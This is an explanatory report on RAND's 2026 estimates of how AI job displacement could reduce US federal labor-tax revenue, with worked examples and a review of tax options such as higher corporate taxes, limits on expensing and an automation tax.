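# RAND's 2026 analysis of AI job displacement, federal revenue and tax options

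## How federal revenue depends on wages, and what RAND published

In November 2026, the research institute RAND published an estimate that artificial intelligence (AI) could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. The US government gets about two-thirds of its revenue from taxes on labor. In *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, Jeffrey Wenger and two RAND colleagues (2026) conclude from these figures that the federal budget faces a real risk, especially if AI takes over the work of the top tenth of earners.

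Displacement here means that AI does work people once did, whether or not those people find other jobs. Labor taxes are the payroll tax on wages plus the part of the individual income tax that falls on wages and other pay for work. The rest of the income tax falls on income such as dividends, rent and gains from selling shares. Employers and employees share the payroll tax, which pays for Social Security (the public pension and disability program) and part of Medicare (health insurance, mainly for people over 65).

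If people are paid for fewer hours, both labor taxes bring in less. The size of the drop depends on whether displaced workers find new jobs and on how much AI companies charge. RAND built four scenarios from these two uncertainties.

### Federal revenue by source

The dollar amounts and shares of gross domestic product (GDP, the economy's total output) below come from *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that analyzes the budget for Congress. They cover fiscal 2025, which ended on September 30, 2025. The shares of revenue are calculated from the dollar amounts.

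| Source | Fiscal 2025, $ billions | Share of revenue | Share of GDP, 2025 | Average share of GDP, 1976–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | 2,656 | 51% | 8.7% | 8.0% |
| Payroll taxes | 1,748 | 33% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Corporate income taxes | 452 | 9% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Customs duties | 195 | 4% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Other | 183 | 3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Total | 5,235 | 100% | 17.2% | 17.3% |

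Individual income and payroll taxes averaged about 81 percent of federal revenue over the 50 years to 2025, and made up 84 percent in 2025. The corporate income tax, which would apply most directly to AI companies' profits, raised about a tenth as much as those two taxes combined.

*US annual budget gap hits nearly $2 trillion, largest in 5 years* (Burns, 2026) reports the Treasury's fiscal 2026 totals, released in October. The government took in a record $5.40 trillion and spent $7.40 trillion, leaving a deficit of $1.99 trillion. Debt service took $1.36 trillion. Any loss of labor taxes would therefore come on top of an already large deficit.

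Revenue that doesn't depend on wages can also shrink quickly, as customs duties did in fiscal 2026. In February, CBO expected them to bring in $418 billion that year. The Supreme Court then struck down a large part of President Trump's tariffs, the government refunded $145 billion, and by Burns's account net tariff income came to about $173 billion. Wage-related revenue held up better. Higher income and payroll tax collections helped increase total receipts over the first nine months of the year, according to CBO estimates in The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

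Corporate tax receipts fell in fiscal 2025, while total revenue rose by 6 percent (CBO 2025). In its February projections, CBO expects corporate tax to fall further, from 1.5 percent of GDP in 2025 to 1.2 percent in 2036. Individual income and payroll taxes still supply about 83 percent of revenue in 2036, even with tariff income projected before the Supreme Court's ruling. The projections do not suggest that the government will stop depending on these two taxes if Congress leaves the law unchanged.

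Many other rich countries have another large source of revenue, the value-added tax (VAT), which is a tax on consumer spending that governments collect at each stage of production (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026, *The future of tax policy*). The United States has no federal VAT. Its sales taxes go mostly to the states, and consumption taxes provide only a small part of federal revenue.

### Two-thirds, three-quarters or 84 percent

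Writers on AI and taxes give three different figures for how much federal revenue comes from labor, mainly because they count different portions of the individual income tax as a tax on work.

The highest figure is 84 percent. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), the RAND report that came before the November brief, gives it as the share of 2024 revenue from individual and payroll taxes, and describes both taxes as collected from labor income. That description is loose, because people also pay individual income tax on dividends and on gains from selling shares. The 84 percent is therefore best read as a ceiling on the share that comes from labor income. Tax on dividends and gains doesn't disappear when AI takes over somebody's job, and tax on gains could well grow if AI pushes up share prices.

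Using 2023 data, Korinek and Lockwood estimate that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on wages. Payroll taxes supplied about 36 percent of federal tax revenue and individual income taxes about 49 percent. Roughly one-fifth of the income tax came from business and investment income. Excluding that fifth leaves about 39 percent, and adding the payroll tax brings the total to 75 percent.

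However, their remaining four-fifths includes retirement income as well as wages. Much retirement income is pay that people earned earlier and set aside, so over a lifetime it makes some sense to count the tax on it as a tax on labor. But an AI system that displaces an accountant this year does not affect the pension of an accountant who retired ten years ago.

Wenger and his colleagues use the narrowest figure, about two-thirds. Two-thirds of the $5,235 billion in federal revenue for fiscal 2025 is $3,490 billion. Payroll taxes account for $1,748 billion of that, so the other $1,742 billion has to be income tax on pay, which is about 66 percent of all individual income tax. Korinek and Lockwood's method counts about 80 percent. Retirement income may explain much of the difference. The profits of owner-run businesses may explain some too, since they partly reward the owner's own work and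 analysts can reasonably count them as pay or not.

The gap between two-thirds and 84 percent of fiscal 2025 revenue is more than $900 billion, about twice what the corporate income tax raised. Two-thirds is the most useful of the three figures for judging how much revenue is exposed when AI displaces workers, because it comes closest to counting only the tax on current pay.

### Why it matters whose jobs go

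If labor taxes had come in 10 percent lower in fiscal 2025, the government would have lost about $350 billion, more than three-quarters of what it collected in corporate income tax. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that nobody finds new work, that other taxes stay the same, and that the lost hours would have brought in an average amount of tax.

The last assumption is probably the weakest. Wenger and his colleagues expect displacement to hit highly paid workers hardest, such as lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals. These workers pay a lot of income tax. According to the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, the top 10 percent of earners paid 70.5 percent of federal income taxes in 2023, while the bottom half, with incomes below $53,801, paid 3.3 percent.

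Applied to fiscal 2025 income tax receipts, those percentages come to roughly $1.9 trillion from the top tenth and $88 billion from the bottom half. The top tenth's income tax would be about 36 percent of all federal revenue. Price and Suresh conclude that because income is so concentrated in well-paid white-collar jobs, replacing those jobs would have an outsize effect on the budget.

Part of what top earners pay is tax on investments, which does not depend on their having a job, so their share of income taxes is not a clean measure of the tax on high salaries. NTU reports that the top 1 percent paid nearly 46 percent of all income taxes in 2021 and a smaller share afterward, and attributes the decline largely to weaker capital gains.

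High earners also pay a much smaller share of the payroll tax than of the income tax. The Social Security part of the payroll tax applies only to wages up to an annual ceiling, so an executive who earns five times the ceiling pays no more of it than someone who just reaches it. When a well-paid lawyer loses a job, the government loses mostly income tax, but when a file clerk does, it loses mostly payroll tax, which funds Social Security and Medicare.

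### Labor share, capital income and rent

Much of the dispute over what to tax instead of wages is about how income is divided between people who work and people who own assets.

The labor share is the percentage of national income paid to people for their work. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, stresses that the US share has been steady, staying largely between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023. Korinek and Lockwood stress that it has declined in recent decades. These claims can both be true, because the share can fall several points within that range, and in an economy as large as that of the US, a few points are a lot of money.

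Capital income is income from owning things, such as profits, dividends, interest, gains on assets and the rent a landlord collects.

AI can turn wages into profit. Suppose a company replaces a bookkeeper who earned $80,000 with software that costs very little to run, and keeps the savings. Most of the $80,000 becomes profit, which is subject to corporate income tax instead of payroll tax. Price and Suresh find that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor.

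Economists also split profit into two parts. One is the normal return, which is the profit just large enough to make an investment worth making. If investors can get 6 percent elsewhere at similar risk, a $1 million server room has to earn $60,000 a year to be worth building.

Anything above that is called economic rent. If the server room earns $200,000 a year because its owner holds data that no rival can copy, the extra $140,000 is rent. Korinek and Lockwood list unique datasets, unimproved land, radio spectrum rights and monopoly profits among the likely sources of rent in an economy built on AI.

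The distinction matters for taxes because the owner would still build the server room if the government took a large share of the $140,000, but a tax on the first $60,000 might stop the project. Korinek and Lockwood concede that the two are difficult to tell apart in practice, and a company's accounts do not list them separately.

### The RAND publications

RAND, a nonprofit research institution, published a working paper on this subject in 2025. On August 25, 2026, it replaced that paper with the peer-reviewed report by Carter C. Price and Akshaya Suresh, which is now the version to cite. The brief, by Price, Monique Martineau and Wenger, followed on November 18, 2026.

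RAND's 2026 brief estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of hours worked over 15 years. That estimate does not appear in RAND's published summary of its August 2026 report. In the report, Price and Suresh simulate one case in which AI replaces all human labor and a transitional case in which it displaces 10 percent of the workforce. The 10 percent is an assumption used to model the effect on revenue, and it counts workers rather than hours, so neither figure confirms the other.

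The August paper puts the government's dependence on labor for revenue at 84 percent, while the November paper gives a more careful figure of two-thirds.

The recommendations also differ in scope, with Price and Suresh going well beyond taxes. They would shift revenue collection toward corporate and excise taxes (taxes on particular goods or services) and end tax avoidance schemes such as moving intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries. They also discuss how to maintain spending if AI makes prices fall, how to support incomes if demand for labor collapses, and whether to regulate, impose special taxes on, or even nationalize AI systems that yield windfall profits for a few firms.

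Wenger and his colleagues limit themselves to the tax code. They report that RAND researchers mapped its existing provisions to find changes that would stabilize revenue while preserving the incentive to employ people. The brief covers RAND's tax options, and the August report contains the simulations behind the revenue findings.

According to the brief, RAND received funding for the research from the Diller-von Furstenberg Family Foundation, the charity of media executive Barry Diller and fashion designer Diane von Furstenberg, and from Pershing Square Philanthropies, which hedge fund manager Bill Ackman co-founded. The budget model has "von Furstenberg" in its name, but its initial funding came from the foundation of Seattle venture capitalist Nick Hanauer and Leslie Hanauer. RAND says in its standard notice that its publications do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients and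 sponsors.

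## How RAND estimated the effect on revenue

If AI displaced a tenth of US workers and they stayed out of work, federal revenue would fall, even if AI companies made large profits. If those workers found similar jobs, revenue could rise, because the government would tax both their new pay and the extra profits. According to a secondary account of RAND's November brief, the change in revenue ranges from a gain of 1.0 percent of GDP to a loss of 1.6 percent. At fiscal 2025 GDP, that is a range from about $300 billion more a year to about $490 billion less.

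### Two questions and four scenarios

Price and Suresh set out four scenarios, which differ in whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or only about what their systems cost to run.

The effect on labor taxes depends on whether people who lose jobs to AI find new ones. A worker who finds another job at similar pay keeps paying about the same income and payroll tax, while one who never works again pays neither.

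The price of AI determines who gets the money that employers save on wages. Suppose an insurance company pays a claims analyst $100,000, and an AI system can do the same work for $5,000 in computing costs. Under monopoly pricing, where only one company sells a system that good, it might charge $80,000. The AI company then makes a profit of $75,000 and the insurer saves $20,000. Most of the old salary has become profit, which is subject to corporate income tax.

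With at-cost pricing, several companies sell equally good systems, and competition pushes the price down to about $5,000. The insurer's rivals can buy the same systems, so they cut their premiums to win customers, and the insurer has to cut its own. The savings go to people who buy insurance. Neither the insurer nor the AI company makes much extra profit, so the government has little extra to tax.

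Price and Suresh apply the framework to the displacement of 10 percent of the workforce and of the entire workforce. If nobody worked for pay, the government would lose all labor taxes, roughly 11.5 percent of GDP. The 10 percent case is much more useful for planning because it is far closer to the estimate in RAND's brief of how many workers AI could displace over the next 15 years.

### What the budget model calculates

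Wenger and his colleagues used RAND's budget model to estimate income, payroll and corporate tax receipts under different assumptions about employment and AI prices. Wenger, who runs the model with Price, described how it works in RAND's February 2026 podcast *Breaking Down the Federal Budget*.

Many budget models have only a few settings for taxes, such as the overall corporate tax rate. RAND trained an AI system to break the federal tax code into small pieces and label what each piece refers to, such as a particular kind of company. The researchers then linked the provisions to one another and to the forms that people and companies file, which lets them calculate how a change in one corporate tax provision affects another. They add up the effects on individual people and companies to get results for the whole economy. The model also covers federal spending.

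This level of detail is useful for studying displacement because the government collects very different amounts from a clerk and a lawyer. But it doesn't help predict how many clerks or lawyers will lose their jobs. The researchers choose the level of displacement, whether displaced workers find new work and how companies price AI. The model then calculates the resulting revenue.

The main results also appear to be based on current tax rates. Price and Suresh conclude that extra corporate profits would not fully make up for lost labor taxes unless Congress raised corporate rates significantly. Congress might well do that if revenue fell, so the scenarios are best read as estimates of what would happen if it did nothing.

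Wenger also said in the podcast that forecasts are safer when economists can study similar past events. Congress has changed the corporate tax rate many times, so economists can look at how companies responded. They had no such record when COVID-19 arrived. People switched from restaurant meals and haircuts to goods, which strained supply chains, and forecasters had to work out the consequences from theory.

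AI displacement on this scale would resemble the pandemic more than a change in tax rates. RAND can calculate the tax on a lost salary quite accurately, because tax law specifies what a person with that salary owes. It has much less information for estimating how much households would cut their spending or how much prices would fall, so the results that depend on these responses are less reliable.

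### One $200,000 job in four scenarios

The calculation below, which is not RAND's, shows where the gains and losses come from. It is for a financial analyst who is single, earns $200,000 and has no other income. It uses 2026 federal tax rates and the standard deduction, and assumes that AI costs almost nothing to run.

The analyst owes about $36,700 in income tax. The analyst and the employer each pay half of the payroll tax of about $28,700, so the government collects about $65,400 in labor taxes.

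Now the employer replaces the analyst with AI, and the $200,000 salary becomes profit. The federal corporate tax rate is 21 percent, so the government collects $42,000. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a company that replaces an employee with AI also stops paying its share of the payroll tax. That adds about $14,300, which brings the total profit to about $214,300 and the corporate tax to about $45,000.

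| Scenario | Labor taxes | Corporate tax on the saved pay | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly pricing, analyst finds a similar job | $65,400 | $45,000 | +$45,000 |
| Monopoly pricing, analyst finds no job | $0 | $45,000 | −$20,400 |
| At-cost pricing, analyst finds a similar job | $65,400 | $0 | $0 |
| At-cost pricing, analyst finds no job | $0 | $0 | −$65,400 |

If the analyst finds no new job, the government loses almost a third of what it used to collect when AI is sold at monopoly prices, and all of it when AI is sold at cost. The table shows no change when AI is sold at cost and the analyst finds similar work, but it omits the effect of falling prices on companies' existing profits.

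Displacement also changes the type of tax collected. Corporate income tax goes into the general budget, so in the case of monopoly pricing with no new job, Social Security and Medicare lose $28,700 in payroll tax and get none of the $45,000 in corporate tax unless Congress transfers it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* calls this ironic because the programs that support workers would lose money just as displacement made workers need them more.

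The table leaves out the tax that shareholders may also pay on the same profit. According to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), the top federal rate on long-term capital gains is 23.8 percent. The same top rate applies to most dividends. If the company paid everything left after corporate tax to shareholders who owe that rate, they would pay about $40,300 in tax. The government would then collect about $85,300 in all, more than it got from the analyst's job.

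That is unlikely to happen in full. Axios notes that much capital is in retirement accounts and charitable endowments, which the law shields from tax. Investors also owe no tax on rising share prices until they sell. To close the $20,400 gap, about half of the profit left after corporate tax would have to go to shareholders who pay the top rate on it in the same year. So there is a loss in this example, but its size is uncertain and depends a great deal on who owns the company.

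### Would the corporate tax rate have to double?

Price and Suresh find that the corporate rate would have to roughly double, from 21 percent to about 42 percent, to match the rates on labor, but a smaller increase would replace the revenue lost in the example. The government collected $65,400 on a job that cost the employer $214,300, or 30.5 percent. A corporate rate of 30.5 percent, a little less than one and a half times today's rate, would raise the same amount.

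The answer changes with the salary. The next table uses the same assumptions for three single workers.

| Salary | Labor taxes | Labor taxes as a share of the employer's cost | Corporate tax if the same amount became profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $14,200 | 22.0% | $13,600 |
| $200,000 | $65,400 | 30.5% | $45,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $379,100 | 36.9% | $215,400 |

The government would collect nearly as much tax from the profit as from the pay of the worker on $60,000, but it would lose more than 40 percent of the tax on the executive's $1 million. Labor taxes reach about 40 percent, close to double the corporate rate, only on income in the top tax bracket. This supports RAND's view that losing highly paid jobs would harm the budget most. It also means that replacing the lost tax would not always require a doubled corporate rate, at least if companies really pay 21 percent.

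Most companies pay less than that, because they can deduct investments, claim credits and move profits abroad. Corporate profits have been more than 10 percent of GDP in recent years, and corporate income tax raised 1.5 percent of GDP in fiscal 2025. On those figures, the tax takes at most about 15 percent of profits. Individual income tax makes up part of the shortfall, because the owners of some corporations pay it on the profits instead. Doubling 15 percent gives 30 percent, almost exactly the rate on the $200,000 job.

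RAND's statement is therefore correct if it refers to the tax that companies actually pay, but if it refers to the 21 percent rate set by law, it is correct only for very high salaries.

Doubling the rate would probably not double the revenue, though. Wenger said in RAND's podcast that changes in corporate tax rates can give companies an incentive to move income and intellectual property abroad. A government that relied on a much higher corporate rate would have to limit these moves, which is one reason Price and Suresh pair higher corporate taxes with measures against tax avoidance.

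### How large the changes in revenue are

The secondary account of the brief gives total revenue changes for three of the four scenarios. With monopoly pricing, revenue rises by 1.0 percent of GDP if there are new jobs and falls by 1.3 percent if there are none. In the worst case, presumably at-cost pricing and no new jobs, revenue falls by 1.6 percent. The account does not divide these totals between labor taxes and corporate tax.

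These figures are secondhand, so their plausibility is worth checking. The checks below are rough calculations from budget totals and are not RAND's.

The gain of 1.0 percent is easy to reproduce. Pay, including benefits, is about half of GDP. If a tenth of it became profit, profits would rise by about 5 percent of GDP, and a 21 percent tax on that would raise just over 1 percent of GDP. Labor taxes would stay the same, because the displaced workers would have similar jobs. The account therefore probably describes the case in which AI displaces 10 percent of the workforce, since full displacement would produce far larger numbers.

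The revenue losses are larger than they would be if job losses were spread evenly across workers. Labor taxes are about 11.5 percent of GDP, so losing a tenth of them would cost about 1.15 percent of GDP. A loss of 1.6 percent of GDP equals about 14 percent of labor taxes. If the loss came only from labor taxes, the displaced workers would have to have been paying about 40 percent more tax per person than the average worker. That fits Wenger and his colleagues' expectation that AI will hit highly paid workers hardest.

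Price and Suresh point out that most households pay for their spending out of wages, so job losses would reduce other businesses' sales and the tax they pay. If that effect were large enough, displacing fairly average workers could also produce a loss of 1.6 percent. The totals alone are not enough to tell which explanation matters more.

The worst case, a revenue loss of 1.6 percent of GDP, is well below what the government would lose if AI displaced the entire best-paid tenth of workers. The top tenth of earners pay $1.9 trillion in income tax. Even if only half of that were tax on pay, losing it would cost about 3 percent of GDP, before counting any payroll tax.

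The three figures are also hard to reconcile. With monopoly pricing, revenue is 2.3 percent of GDP lower if displaced workers find no jobs than if they find similar ones. That difference equals a fifth of all labor taxes, though displaced workers are a tenth of the workforce. Moving from monopoly to at-cost pricing should then remove the extra corporate tax, about 1 percent of GDP, and bring the loss to about 2.3 percent, but the account gives 1.6 percent.

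Some of the difference could come from how households and businesses respond to lower prices, and some from measuring revenue against a shrinking GDP. Either way, the safest conclusion is that displacement without new jobs would cost the government between 1 and 2 percent of GDP a year, or roughly $300 billion to $600 billion at the size of the economy in fiscal 2025.

### The comparison with a recession

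Price and Suresh conclude that the shock to the budget would be equivalent to a recession even if displaced workers looked for and found new jobs at similar pay. Yet the scenario with monopoly pricing and new jobs shows a gain of 1.0 percent of GDP. These results seem contradictory, but they are compatible if the shock comes while people are looking for work and the gain comes after they find it. During the search, people pay little tax and spend less. Once they have new jobs, the government collects the old labor taxes again, along with tax on the new profits.

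Recessions reduce revenue in much the same way. Many people lose their jobs at once and spend less, so businesses earn less and lay off more people. After the 2008 financial crisis, federal revenue fell from about 17 percent of GDP in fiscal 2008 to less than 15 percent in fiscal 2009. Job losses explain only part of that drop, because falling share prices and temporary tax cuts also contributed.

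The revenue loss of 1.3 to 1.6 percent of GDP in RAND's scenarios without new jobs is smaller than that. But revenue recovers after a recession as companies start hiring again. If AI keeps doing the work and displaced workers don't find other jobs, the loss continues every year until Congress changes the tax code.

For workers who find new jobs, the annual revenue loss depends heavily on how quickly AI displaces them. Suppose AI displaced a tenth of workers all at once, and each took six months to find a similar job. The government would lose half a year of labor taxes on a tenth of all pay, or about $175 billion. If the same displacement were spread evenly over 15 years, the period in Wenger and his colleagues' estimate, the loss would be about $12 billion a year, a small fraction of a budget of more than $5 trillion.

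This calculation leaves out the fall in spending, which would make a sudden shock worse. It also assumes that displaced workers earn average pay. But a recession is a good comparison only if the displacement happens within a year or two. If displacement were spread over 15 years and people moved into similar jobs, it would look more like ordinary labor market turnover.

### How falling prices would reduce revenue

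The government taxes dollars of income. If AI makes goods and services much cheaper, people can be just as well off while earning and spending fewer dollars, but tax revenue then falls.

A hypothetical small firm prepares 1,000 tax returns a year for $300 each. It takes in $300,000, pays its staff $250,000 and makes a profit of $50,000. Then AI systems that can prepare a return for $10 become available, and competition brings the price down to about that. Customers still get 1,000 returns but now pay $10,000 in total, so output measured in dollars falls by $290,000. The government loses the labor taxes on $250,000 of pay and the corporate tax on $50,000 of profit.

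Price and Suresh expect that AI sold at or near the cost of inference, meaning the cost of running a trained model, could replace or undercut many existing firms, shrinking or eliminating their profits. At-cost pricing can therefore reduce corporate tax receipts below their present level, as well as remove the extra profits that monopoly pricing would create. This means revenue could fall even if every displaced worker found a similar job.

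The firm's former customers now have $290,000 to spend on other things. If they spend it on restaurants and home repairs, those businesses earn more and hire more people, and the government recovers at least some of the lost revenue. Deflation, a fall in prices across the whole economy, requires total spending to grow more slowly than output, so cheaper tax returns alone do not cause it.

AI could have this effect if it lowered prices in many industries at once while displaced workers cut their spending. Price and Suresh warn that deflation could then feed on itself. People put off purchases because they expect lower prices, companies sell less and cut pay, and spending falls again. The researchers suggest that monetary or fiscal policy, such as interest rate cuts by the Federal Reserve or more government spending, could help stop such a spiral. They advise caution because extra spending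 would add to the federal debt.

The Federal Reserve aims for inflation of 2 percent a year and would try to prevent a general fall in prices. Deflation would reduce revenue most if the Fed failed or acted too late. Revenue losses from economy-wide deflation are therefore less certain than the loss of labor taxes, which follows directly from people losing their pay. The evidence from AI prices so far is mixed on whether at-cost pricing is realistic.

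Deflation would also hurt the budget in a way that revenue as a share of GDP doesn't show. If revenue fell by 10 percent while falling prices reduced GDP by 5 percent, revenue as a share of GDP would fall by only 0.9 percentage points, from 17.2 percent to 16.3 percent. The government would still owe its lenders the same number of dollars. Social Security benefits would not shrink either, because the law raises them when prices rise but doesn't cut them when prices fall. If the GDP in RAND's figures includes the effects of deflation, the worst-case loss of 1.6 percent understates the harm to the budget.

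### What the scenarios leave open

RAND's four scenarios are extremes. In practice, some displaced workers will find similar jobs, some will take lower pay and some will stop working. AI companies may be able to charge high prices for legal work but almost nothing for translation.

If the $200,000 analyst finds a new job at $100,000, labor taxes fall from $65,400 to about $28,500. They fall by more than half because income tax rates rise with income. The government still gains about $8,100 under monopoly pricing, because it collects $45,000 in corporate tax, but it loses about $36,900 under at-cost pricing. The government could therefore lose substantial revenue even with low unemployment, if AI were cheap and people moved from well-paid jobs to ordinary ones.

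RAND also doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios. It estimates a loss of 1.6 percent of GDP if AI displaces a tenth of workers, they don't find jobs and AI is cheap, but it doesn't forecast that this will happen. RAND's overview of its work on AI policy, *The Future of AI Policy Is the Future of Competing Demands*, describes potential gains for productivity and the federal debt but only limited visibility into the effects on the labor market. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) similarly compare several long-term scenarios in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* because they consider the nature, timing and size of AI's effects highly uncertain.

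Faster economic growth could offset part of the loss. Wenger said in RAND's podcast that the government needs to raise taxes and increase productivity to reduce its debt, and hoped AI would help with productivity. Axios reported in July that the Budget Lab at Yale had modeled an AI productivity boom and found it would improve the federal budget, but by less than people might expect, because income would shift from workers to the owners of capital.

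RAND's revenue figures also leave out changes in federal spending. People who lose their jobs may claim unemployment benefits, qualify for Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) or start collecting Social Security early. In the two scenarios without new jobs, Price and Suresh suggest that the government might need a universal income or another transfer program to keep households spending, and they stress that the program would need reliable funding. With this extra spending, the deficit would grow by more than the lost revenue.

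## The tax changes RAND puts forward

Both income support and existing government programs would need funding that doesn't depend on wages. Wenger and his colleagues say tax reform should aim to raise demand for human labor and replace lost wage taxes with revenue from other sources. *Tax Code Analysis Tool 1.0* (Price, Bueno and colleagues, 2026) presents software to help find provisions to change. The software maps the tax code in much the same way as RAND's budget model.

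Most of the measures Price and Suresh recommend, such as higher corporate and excise taxes, would replace revenue or support household incomes. Raising demand for labor involves other tax rules, which set what a company can deduct when it hires a person or buys a machine. Price and Suresh name no change to those rules in their summary, but other researchers have proposed several.

### How the tax code treats a worker and a machine

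A company pays corporate tax on its income minus its costs. It deducts wages in the year it pays them. Machines and software last for years, so the traditional rule, called depreciation, spreads the deduction for their cost over several years. Under expensing, the company deducts the whole cost in the year it buys them.

The 2017 tax law let companies immediately deduct 100 percent of the cost of equipment and software, up from 50 percent. That share began to shrink in 2023, but Congress permanently restored it to 100 percent in 2025.

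Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) of the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a progressive think tank, argue in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* that this favors machines over people. In their example, one company buys a $500,000 machine, perhaps with a ten-year loan, and deducts the full price in the first year. Another company pays an employee $500,000 over ten years and deducts $50,000 a year.

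The tax advantage in the example is smaller than it seems. Both companies deduct $500,000 in total, which saves each of them $105,000 in tax at the 21 percent corporate rate. The company that buys the machine only gets its savings earlier, which is worth about $23,000 if money earns 6 percent a year.

Even this advantage depends on the loan. A company that pays cash spends and deducts $500,000 in the first year, just as an employer deducts wages when it pays them. A company that borrows also pays interest. At 6 percent, repaying $500,000 over ten years costs about $68,000 a year, or $679,000 in total, so the borrower spends considerably more than the employer.

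The bigger difference is in how the government taxes the machine's earnings and the worker's. With expensing, the government in effect buys a 21 percent share in the machine. It gives up $105,000 in tax at the start and then collects 21 percent of the machine's earnings. If the machine earns only the normal return, those earnings are worth $500,000 at the time of purchase and the tax on them is worth $105,000, so the net tax is zero. If the earnings are worth $700,000, the government comes out $42,000 ahead, which is 21 percent of the extra $200,000. Expensing therefore removes the tax on the normal return but keeps the tax on economic rent.

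A worker's pay is still taxed even though the employer deducts it. If the worker is single and earns $50,000 a year, the worker and employer together pay about $7,650 in payroll tax, and the worker pays about $3,800 in income tax. Over ten years, these taxes total about $115,000.

If Congress replaced expensing with equal deductions over ten years, the government would gain about $23,000 from the machine, measured at the time of purchase. Measured the same way, the labor taxes are worth about $89,000, so ending expensing would close only about a quarter of the gap in this example.

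These figures overstate the gap if American workers built the machine, because part of its price paid their wages, which the government also taxed. This applies to a robot built in Ohio, but much less to an additional copy of an AI system, which takes almost no labor to produce.

Wamhoff and colleagues' case is strongest on interest deductions. Expensing already removes the tax on the normal return, so deducting interest as well can turn the tax into a subsidy. In this example, the interest deductions are worth about $30,000 at the time of purchase. For larger companies, the law generally limits interest deductions to 30 percent of earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. Wamhoff and colleagues want a much stricter limit, and say that even many supporters of expensing worry about combining it with nearly unlimited interest deductions.

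RAND also suggests making companies deduct the cost of equipment over the period in which it wears out or generates income, rather than all at once, which is known as expensing. As of August 2026, no bill in Congress would have ended expensing for all companies. Senator Mark Warner had proposed a narrower measure that would make the most generous deductions for data centers depend on their environmental and energy-efficient design.

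Many companies pay for AI systems by subscription or by use, and they can deduct those fees right away whatever the rules on equipment. Ending expensing would raise taxes on the companies that own the servers, and would affect their customers only if those companies raised prices.

### How large the tax gap is

In 2020, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, measured the gap for the whole economy. They compared effective tax rates, which show how much the government takes after deductions and other special rules. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) summarizes their results:

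| What the government taxes | Period | Effective tax rate |
|---|---|---|
| Software and equipment | 2000 | About 20% |
| Software and equipment | 2010s | About 10% |
| Software and equipment | After the 2017 tax law | 5% |
| Labor | After the 2017 tax law | 25.5% |

Faster deductions account for about half of the fall in the rate on software and equipment. The labor rate covers income taxes, payroll taxes and employer contributions to benefits. Including the government benefits that people lose when they earn more raises it to 33.5 percent.

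The 5 percent estimate assumes full expensing, which was temporary under the 2017 law. The estimate became too low when the deduction began to shrink in 2023, but the 2025 law makes it a reasonable guide again. The true rate may now be lower than 5 percent, because the 2025 law also restored immediate deductions for software that companies develop in the United States, and higher interest rates have made interest deductions more valuable.

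Not everyone agrees that the gap is a flaw in the tax code. The Tax Foundation argues in *Increasing the tax burden on automation hurts workers* that expensing removes a bias against investment, and the Cato Institute (2026) denies that the tax code undertaxes capital relative to labor. The Tax Foundation is right that expensing lets a company deduct the cost of a machine when it pays for it, as it does with wages. But Acemoglu and his coauthors compare the total tax on income from work with the total tax on income from equipment, and by that measure the gap is large.

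### How many jobs a smaller gap could save

Acemoglu and colleagues built a model to find the tax rates that would make households best off while raising the same revenue. Those rates are about 18 percent on labor and about 27 percent on capital. Moving to them from the tax system of the 2010s would raise employment by 4.02 percent and the labor share by 0.78 percentage points.

They also compared the cost of creating jobs through capital and labor tax cuts. By their estimate, capital tax cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s raised employment by about 1 percent, at a cost of more than $162,000 per job. The same money spent on labor tax cuts would have raised employment by 3.56 percent, at less than $46,000 per job. Labor tax cuts raise employment more in the model partly because they discourage automation, while capital tax cuts encourage it.

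If Congress can't change both rates that much, the model supports a tax of about 10 percent on automation. A company would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than about 10 percent. The MIT Stone Center says this would discourage "so-so automation," which displaces workers without making the economy much more productive.

The automation tax would keep a person in work if they do a task for $100 and a machine can do it for $95. It would not stop the insurance company in the earlier example from replacing a $100,000 claims analyst with AI that costs $5,000 to run, because even a 100 percent tax would raise the cost of the AI only to $10,000.

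The tax changes wouldn't necessarily save the analyst's job under monopoly pricing either. An AI company that charges $80,000 for a system that costs $5,000 to run can lower its price to offset a new tax on AI or a cut in the payroll tax. The insurer would still buy the system, and the AI company would earn less profit.

Reducing the tax gap would therefore mainly protect jobs that AI can do only slightly more cheaply than people. This still helps the budget because the government keeps collecting labor taxes on those jobs. But Acemoglu and colleagues made their estimates before today's AI systems existed, and the employment gains they estimated are probably too high for work that AI can do at a small fraction of the cost.

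A payroll tax cut would also cost the government more than $100 billion a year per percentage point, based on fiscal 2025 receipts. That includes revenue from jobs that AI doesn't threaten. Social Security and Medicare would lose the money unless Congress replaced it.

Tax breaks for training would cost less. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, identifies six restrictions in the tax code that discourage investment in workers' skills. For example, an employer can generally give an employee only $5,250 a year tax-free toward education for a new occupation. If a company spends $20,000 in one year on a degree that prepares a bookkeeper for nursing, the bookkeeper may owe tax on $14,750 of it. Loosening these restrictions could help displaced workers qualify for other jobs, but it wouldn't create those jobs.

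### RAND's earlier modeling of automation policy

RAND had already studied whether the government should encourage or restrain automation. In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) distinguished horizontal automation, which displaces human labor, from vertical automation, which improves processes that machines already perform. For example, an insurer automates horizontally when it first hands its claims work to AI, and vertically when it later replaces that system with a better one.

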